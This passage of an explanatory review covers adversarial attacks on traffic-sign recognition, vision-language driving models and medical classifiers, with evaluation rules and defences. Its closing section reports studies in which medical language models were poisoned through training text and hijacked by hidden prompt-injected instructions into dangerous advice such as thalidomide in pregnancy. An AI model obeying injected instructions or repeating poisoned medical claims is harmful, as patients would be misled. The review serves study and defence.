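Adversarial training has lasted better, but it can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The survey reports that a model by Madry and colleagues classified 87% of unaltered images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 94.84% for an ordinary model elsewhere in the same table. The Madry model's accuracy was 46% under an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

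The table lists 79% accuracy for a rival defence, thermometer encoding, against changes of the same size. Different researchers tested the two defences with different attacks, so the figures don't show which is better. For 8 of the 17 defences in the table, Qayyum and colleagues could not find a clearly stated threat model. One defence's reported success rate of 99.1% came from a weak test that used perturbations such as random noise.

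### How to test a defence

Qayyum and colleagues adopt evaluation rules from Carlini and colleagues that would rule out many of these results. The most important rule is to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that defence using full knowledge of how it works. A defence tested only against older attacks may have withstood them just because they weren't designed for it.

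Several of the other rules catch defences that seem strong because the attack has malfunctioned:

- Include an attack that doesn't use gradients, since a defence can make the gradient useless without correcting the model's errors.
- Include an attack that sees only the model's final answer, and one built on a substitute model.
- If the defence uses randomness, average over it when building the attack, and check that the attack works when the random choices are fixed.
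- Check that the attack has had enough steps to converge and that its settings are the best available.
- Remove parts of the defence one at a time, and confirm that the attack succeeds on a similar model with no defence.

The rules also call for both targeted and untargeted attacks, and for tests on data other than images.

Worst-case testing is also useful to a car manufacturer that expects no attackers. Random trials can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion cases from one that never fails, so the manufacturer could use attacks to look for rare accidents.

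Dreossi and colleagues, whom the survey cites, point out that not every misperception leads to a harmful action. If a car mistakes a parked van for a parked lorry, it will probably behave the same way. They recommend studying the errors that matter to the whole system. The survey's headline figures are mostly counts of wrong labels, so they don't show how many of those errors would have changed what a car did.

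### Tests on production cars

Two months after the survey appeared, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, trying published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024.

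The researchers chose three attacks that hide signs and generated each on two publicly available detectors, without access to the cars' software. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They drove each car past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph in good light.

The attacks succeeded in 2 of the 30 combinations, or 6.67%. Their success rate had averaged 51.6% when their inventors tested them on research models other than those they were designed for. Both successes were against the same car's stop sign reader, which each attack fooled in all three attempts. That reader seems to have been more fragile than the research models, on which the same two attacks had succeeded less than half the time.

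Wang and colleagues found one possible reason for the failures. When they showed three of the cars a sign for a second or more and then hid it, the cars kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past the spot. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while one who wants the car to detect a false sign has to succeed only once.

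An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance will hide it throughout with probability

0.9¹⁰ = 35%

An attack that creates a false sign only 10% of the time at each chance will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory in their calculations, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

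But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign reader, and the car that the researchers fooled had it. Differences between the cars' models and the research detectors probably matter too.

The 6.67% may also understate the danger, because the researchers did not test false signs on the cars. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes such a test on the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance camera that recognises 30 km/h signs but not 35 km/h ones. The study changed a 35 to a 30 in a printed lottery advertisement and showed that the camera could mistake numbers in an advertisement for real speed limits. The attack required a number in the right kind of circle but no gradient.

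Wang and colleagues judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to its driver. Failing to display a stop sign is a fault, but an attentive driver would still stop. A self-driving car has no such backup, so the same fault would matter more.

### Vision-language models at the wheel

Some newer driving systems replace separate modules with a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and reasons about them in words. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), these models can explain their decisions and show promise in unexpected situations, but their robustness to printed patches remains a major concern. An explanation might help an engineer trace a mistake, but it does not prevent one, because a model that has misread a sign can still give a plausible reason for driving on.

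Researchers are now testing these systems more realistically than Zhou and colleagues could in 2018. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares several of them in CARLA, a driving simulator in which the model controls the car and each mistake changes its next input. The attacker designs the patches without access to the model's internals. Such tests can measure the effect on the car's behaviour, as Dreossi and colleagues asked.

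*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) concerns attacks that transfer to driving models the attacker cannot inspect, and *ReasonBreak* (2026) examines models that reason before they act. An attacker may not always need a transferable attack. Nvidia announced Alpamayo, a family of open-source driving models, in 2026. If a manufacturer put one of these models into its cars unchanged, attackers would have white-box access to it, as they did to the Gmail file classifier that Google published.

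## Machine learning in hospitals

The healthcare survey by Qayyum and colleagues covers accidents as well as attacks. The version cited here is the January 2020 preprint. They revised the paper that June, and the journal published it online at the end of July.

### One X-ray classifier, five stages

Suppose a hospital wants a model that finds pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Problems can start with data collection, because the equipment adds noise and patients move. (The survey's own example is MRI, where movement matters more than in an X-ray because a scan takes minutes.) Hospitals also tend to leave the work to physician-researchers with little training in computing.

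Next, somebody has to label the images. Expert radiologists are scarce and busy, so trainees or software often do it. Even experts disagree about some cases. The labels may also be too coarse. For example, "pneumothorax" covers both a small lung collapse that needs watching and a large one that needs immediate treatment.

Attackers are most prominent in the training stage. They may add poisoned images to the training data, steal the model, or extract confidential information from it. Engineers can also damage the model by choosing bad settings or stopping training too early.

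At deployment, a second hospital adopts the model. Its machines and imaging protocols differ from the first hospital's, and the resulting distribution shift lowers accuracy. Evasion attacks also happen during deployment.

Qayyum and colleagues call the last stage testing, although it comes after deployment and concerns how people interpret the results. A doctor may take a model's score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of a collapsed lung. That would be wrong if the model had been trained on data in which collapsed lungs were far more common than in the clinic.

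### Accidents and attacks

*Open-Source Clinical Machine Learning Models* describes two failures at NYU Langone Health, neither of which involved an attacker. In one, an upgrade to the electronic records changed the inputs to a model. A monitoring system flagged the change, and staff corrected it. In the other, researchers had trained a model to predict which patients would die within two months. When they tested it on new patients, some people with lung cancer lived longer than predicted. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved a new drug, pembrolizumab, after the model was trained.

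These are different kinds of distribution shift. If x is a patient's record and y is the outcome, the upgrade changed p(x), the mix of inputs the model received, while the drug changed p(y | x), the chance of each outcome for a given record. A monitor that checks only whether the inputs look normal could miss the second change, so the hospital has to track patients' outcomes to catch it.

Treating accidents and attacks together is useful when the same weakness allows both. Ambiguous labels are the clearest example. If experts disagree about an image, the model may learn the wrong answer from it, and a dishonest user can alter a similar image with little risk that a reviewer will object.

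For other weaknesses, the combined treatment obscures a practical difference between accidental faults and attacks. A hospital can estimate from its own records how often a scanner produces a bad image, but not how an attacker will behave, because the attacker may change methods as soon as the hospital adapts. The monitoring system at NYU worked because the altered inputs looked unusual, and an attacker would try to make them look normal.

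The survey's discussion of "adversarial patients" confuses the matter further. The term comes from Papangelou and colleagues, who found that patients with identical predictive features can respond very differently to the same treatment. It does not refer to deliberate attempts to fool a model. If two patients look the same in the data but respond differently, no model can predict both responses correctly from those data, however robust it is. Telling the patients apart requires measuring something else about them.

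Finlayson's team attacked three medical classifiers in 2018. Asked in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) whether such attacks are the biggest concern for machine learning in healthcare, Finlayson answers "Nowhere close!" and lists problems that come to mind sooner, starting with distribution shift.

### What researchers have attacked

The earliest medical attack in the survey is a poisoning attack. In *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2015), Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues generated false records that, when added to the training data, made a model favour a chosen diagnosis or make more mistakes. They tested six learning algorithms on five healthcare datasets. Qayyum and colleagues mention only hypothyroid diagnosis, where the attacker aimed to stop the model from recognising the disease.

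The attacker needed only summary statistics, not the training data itself. The attack sometimes worked even without the statistics, though less well. As a defence, Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues proposed watching for unexpected changes in several measures of accuracy.

The main evidence on evasion attacks comes from Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built separate classifiers for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, pneumothorax in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. All three started from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs.

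The researchers used two kinds of attack. The first was an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, with 20 steps and changes too faint to see. The second was a visible patch, designed to work on any image wherever it appeared. As a control, they also pasted in patches cut from ordinary medical images that the model had classified with high confidence. The classifiers' accuracy was as follows:

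| Alteration | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Finlayson and colleagues designed their black-box attacks on a separately trained model with the same architecture as the target. This made the attacks easier than the name suggests, because an outsider might not know the architecture. Finlayson and colleagues reasonably reply that most successful medical image classifiers start from one of a few public networks, so an attacker could often guess it.

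Medical images are also easier to attack than road signs in one respect. Hospitals take X-rays from set positions at set exposures, so a perturbation doesn't have to work across changes in distance, angle and light.

### Who would gain

Finlayson and colleagues argue that the most likely attackers are people already in the health system who have a financial reason to cheat. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011.

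Their main scenario concerns a dermatologist who profits from unnecessary operations. An insurer requires a classifier to confirm each melanoma before it pays. The dermatologist could submit a picture of someone else's melanoma, but the insurer can check for that because medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Adding a faint perturbation to the real patient's picture fools the classifier while still passing this check. The attack works best on borderline moles, where a human reviewer could not say that the classifier was wrong.

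Drug companies might have a similar motive if regulators let software evaluate the results of clinical trials. An insurer could also gain by altering images so that fewer patients qualify for a costly operation.

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, shifts the emphasis from images to bills. Insurers already used machine learning to process claims, and doctors already chose their billing codes with the insurer's response in mind. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination. It suggested billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure, so that every code on the bill was still true.

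Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that attacks of this kind closely resemble the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, and that the article's recommendations may do more harm than good. The objection seems right for the billing example. If the insurer's model wrongly refuses a patient, making the model harder to influence also makes the refusal harder to correct. The objection is much weaker for the dermatologist, who is deceiving the insurer to operate on healthy people.

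One defence in the *Science* article is to store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured, so that an investigator can detect later changes. This would stop the faint perturbation, but not a patch fixed to the camera lens or a doctor who tilts the camera until the classifier gives the desired answer.

Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in healthcare. In the FAQ, Finlayson adds that attacks on images were still hypothetical in 2019, since no insurers or regulators were known to use image classifiers to approve claims. Finlayson also doubts that many people would use such attacks to injure patients, because researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for a decade and few people seemed motivated to do it.

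### Why laboratory accuracy is not enough

Qayyum and colleagues write that excellent performance in a controlled laboratory "is not evidence of safety". They argue that most patients have common conditions and that a clinician's hardest task is to recognise the rare or hidden ones. A model may see very few examples of these in training.

Overall accuracy can conceal a complete failure on a rare disease. Suppose that 1 patient in 10,000 has the disease, and that a model tells everyone they are healthy. Among a million patients it is wrong about 100 and right about the other 999,900:

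999,900 / 1,000,000 = 99.99%

Another model might detect 99% of the sick and correctly clear 99% of the healthy. It would find 99 of the 100 cases, but its accuracy would be only 99%, lower than that of the useless model. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. A hospital would have to decide whether it could follow up every alarm. Testing the model would also be difficult, because a sample of 10,000 patients would contain one case on average.

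Similarly, in Finlayson and colleagues' control experiment, the chest X-ray model still had an accuracy of 92.1% with an ordinary patch on the image. But its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, fell from 0.937 to 0.539, where guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy probably stayed high because most of the test images were healthy. The task was also easier than clinical work because the researchers compared pneumothorax only with images labelled "no finding", which left out patients with other lung diseases.

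Safety also depends on how well a model detects common diseases. A model that becomes slightly less accurate on a common disease after moving to a new hospital could harm more people than one that misses every case of a very rare disease.

Qayyum and colleagues also argue that existing regulations do not suit models that keep learning from new patients, because regulators certify a product in its current form. They want hospitals to employ engineers and data scientists who regularly check that each system still works.

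The FDA has since dealt with part of this problem. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan for changing a model and testing the changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In January 2025 the agency also published draft guidance that lists data poisoning and evasion among the security threats to AI devices. However, a change plan covers what the manufacturer does to the model, and at NYU the hospital's records and the available treatments changed.

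### Remedies and what they leave open

The survey largely repeats the vehicle survey's classification of defences against adversarial examples. The methods it adds for medicine mostly protect patients' privacy or deal with distribution shift.

Encrypted computation lets people calculate with data they cannot read. In homomorphic encryption, a computer adds or multiplies encrypted numbers, and the owner decrypts the result. Secret sharing splits each number into pieces that mean nothing separately. For example, suppose three hospitals have 12, 30 and 8 cases of a disease and want only the total. They split their numbers into 45 and −33, −10 and 40, and 21 and −13, and send the first piece to one server and the second to another. The servers' totals are 56 and −6, which add up to 50. Neither server learns any hospital's count unless the two collude. (Real systems choose the pieces so that each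 one looks completely random.)

This protects the data from the people doing the calculation. But if one hospital enters a false number, the total will be wrong, and the secrecy makes it harder to find out which hospital entered it.

Differential privacy adds random noise so that the result reveals little about any one patient. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one patient's record, a method M must satisfy

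P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^λ · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set of possible results S. The smaller λ is, the stronger the privacy. (Most authors write ε for this quantity, which is unrelated to the size of a perturbation.) With λ = 0.1, adding or removing one patient can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. For a group of ten patients the factor grows to e¹, or about 2.7.

Noise that hides one patient's contribution also makes it harder to learn from a disease that only a few patients have. Qayyum and colleagues recommend both privacy and attention to rare cases, but don't discuss how to balance them.

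Federated learning keeps the records in each hospital. Every hospital trains the model on its own patients and sends the resulting parameters to a central server, which combines them. In the simplest version, the new model is a weighted average:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ are the parameters from hospital k, nₖ is its number of patients, and n is the total. This method is vulnerable because the server must rely on parameters computed from data it cannot inspect. If nobody limits the size of the updates, a hospital with a twentieth of the patients can cancel out its small weight by multiplying its change by twenty. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* treats this susceptibility to malicious participants as well established. Encrypting the updates would improve privacy but make such a participant harder to detect.

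Causal models address a different weakness. An ordinary model learns what tends to occur together, whereas a doctor wants to know what would happen if the patient received treatment A instead of B. The effect for one patient is

Y(A) − Y(B)

where Y is the outcome under each treatment. Nobody can observe both, so the model has to estimate the missing one from other patients.

The survey cites a well-known case from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model trained on pneumonia patients learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. Their risk was lower because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. If a doctor had used the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have been discharged and died. A causal model can adjust for the treatment if the records show who received it, but it cannot reliably adjust for unrecorded reasons for treating a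 patient, and no one can tell from the data alone whether any are missing.

Domain adaptation is meant to make a model trained in one hospital work in another. In the unsupervised form, the first hospital supplies labelled images and the second supplies only unlabelled ones, so radiologists at the second do not have to label any. This suits a change of scanner, but it would not have solved the pembrolizumab problem, because unlabelled records do not show that patients have begun to live longer.

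Qayyum and colleagues also recommend, following Wiens and colleagues, that mixed teams choose, test and deploy these systems. The teams would include clinicians, engineers, hospital managers, regulators, nurses and patients. A radiologist might notice a bad label that an engineer would miss. But the survey presents no evidence that such teams catch more failures, and does not address who should have the authority to switch off a model when members disagree.

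### Explanations, and the survey's reception

The group returned to medicine with *Explainable, trustworthy, and ethical machine learning for healthcare* (Rasheed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2022), a survey on which Qadir is the last author. It reviews methods for explaining a model's decisions to doctors and patients. Rasheed and colleagues argue that explanations can increase trust and help resolve ethical problems, and they discuss security and robustness as further obstacles.

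The 2020 survey gives a reason for caution about this approach. It reports that Carlini defeated a defence that used the interpretable parts of a face recognition network to detect adversarial examples.

The 2020 survey by Qayyum and colleagues has 456 citations, according to Birmingham City University's research portal. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a review for radiologists, credits Qayyum with the three-part grouping of defences that appears in both surveys.

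Qadir also received a 2023 prize from the IEEE Engineering in Medicine and Biology Society. The prize is for individual papers, and according to NTU (2023), the third prize that year went to a study of sleep stages. Qadir's prize was plausibly for the healthcare survey, since the society sponsors the journal that published it, but this is unconfirmed.

### Medical language models

The survey treats language models only as tools for extracting information from clinical notes. Newer models also give medical advice, and they learn from web pages that anyone can write.

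In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (word fragments) with medical misinformation made models trained on it more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as saying that 2,000 planted articles increased harmful content by 4.8%.

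That is a modest increase. More worryingly, the poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. This supports the survey's warning about laboratory performance. It also counts against the defence that Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues proposed in 2015, because a hospital that monitored only those scores would have seen nothing wrong.

Alber and colleagues suggest checking a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships. Their check caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. Those two figures imply the share of flagged content that really was harmful:

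0.857 × 0.919 / (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) = 80%

About one warning in five was false. The check also depends on the database being up to date, which could be a problem when a new drug changes the right answer.

An attacker can also manipulate a finished model. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues inserted hidden instructions into simulated conversations between patients and commercial models. The attacks succeeded in 94.4% of trials. In the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending thalidomide in pregnancy, they succeeded in 91.7%.

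*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, also from 2025, reports that manipulated models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models could give plausible reasons for the bad advice. Most of the unmanipulated models also failed to recommend vaccines to some patients, so a doctor who saw one odd recommendation might not be able to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

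All three studies are experiments. They show that a new kind of model also has this weakness, but they do not document an attack on a clinical system in use.
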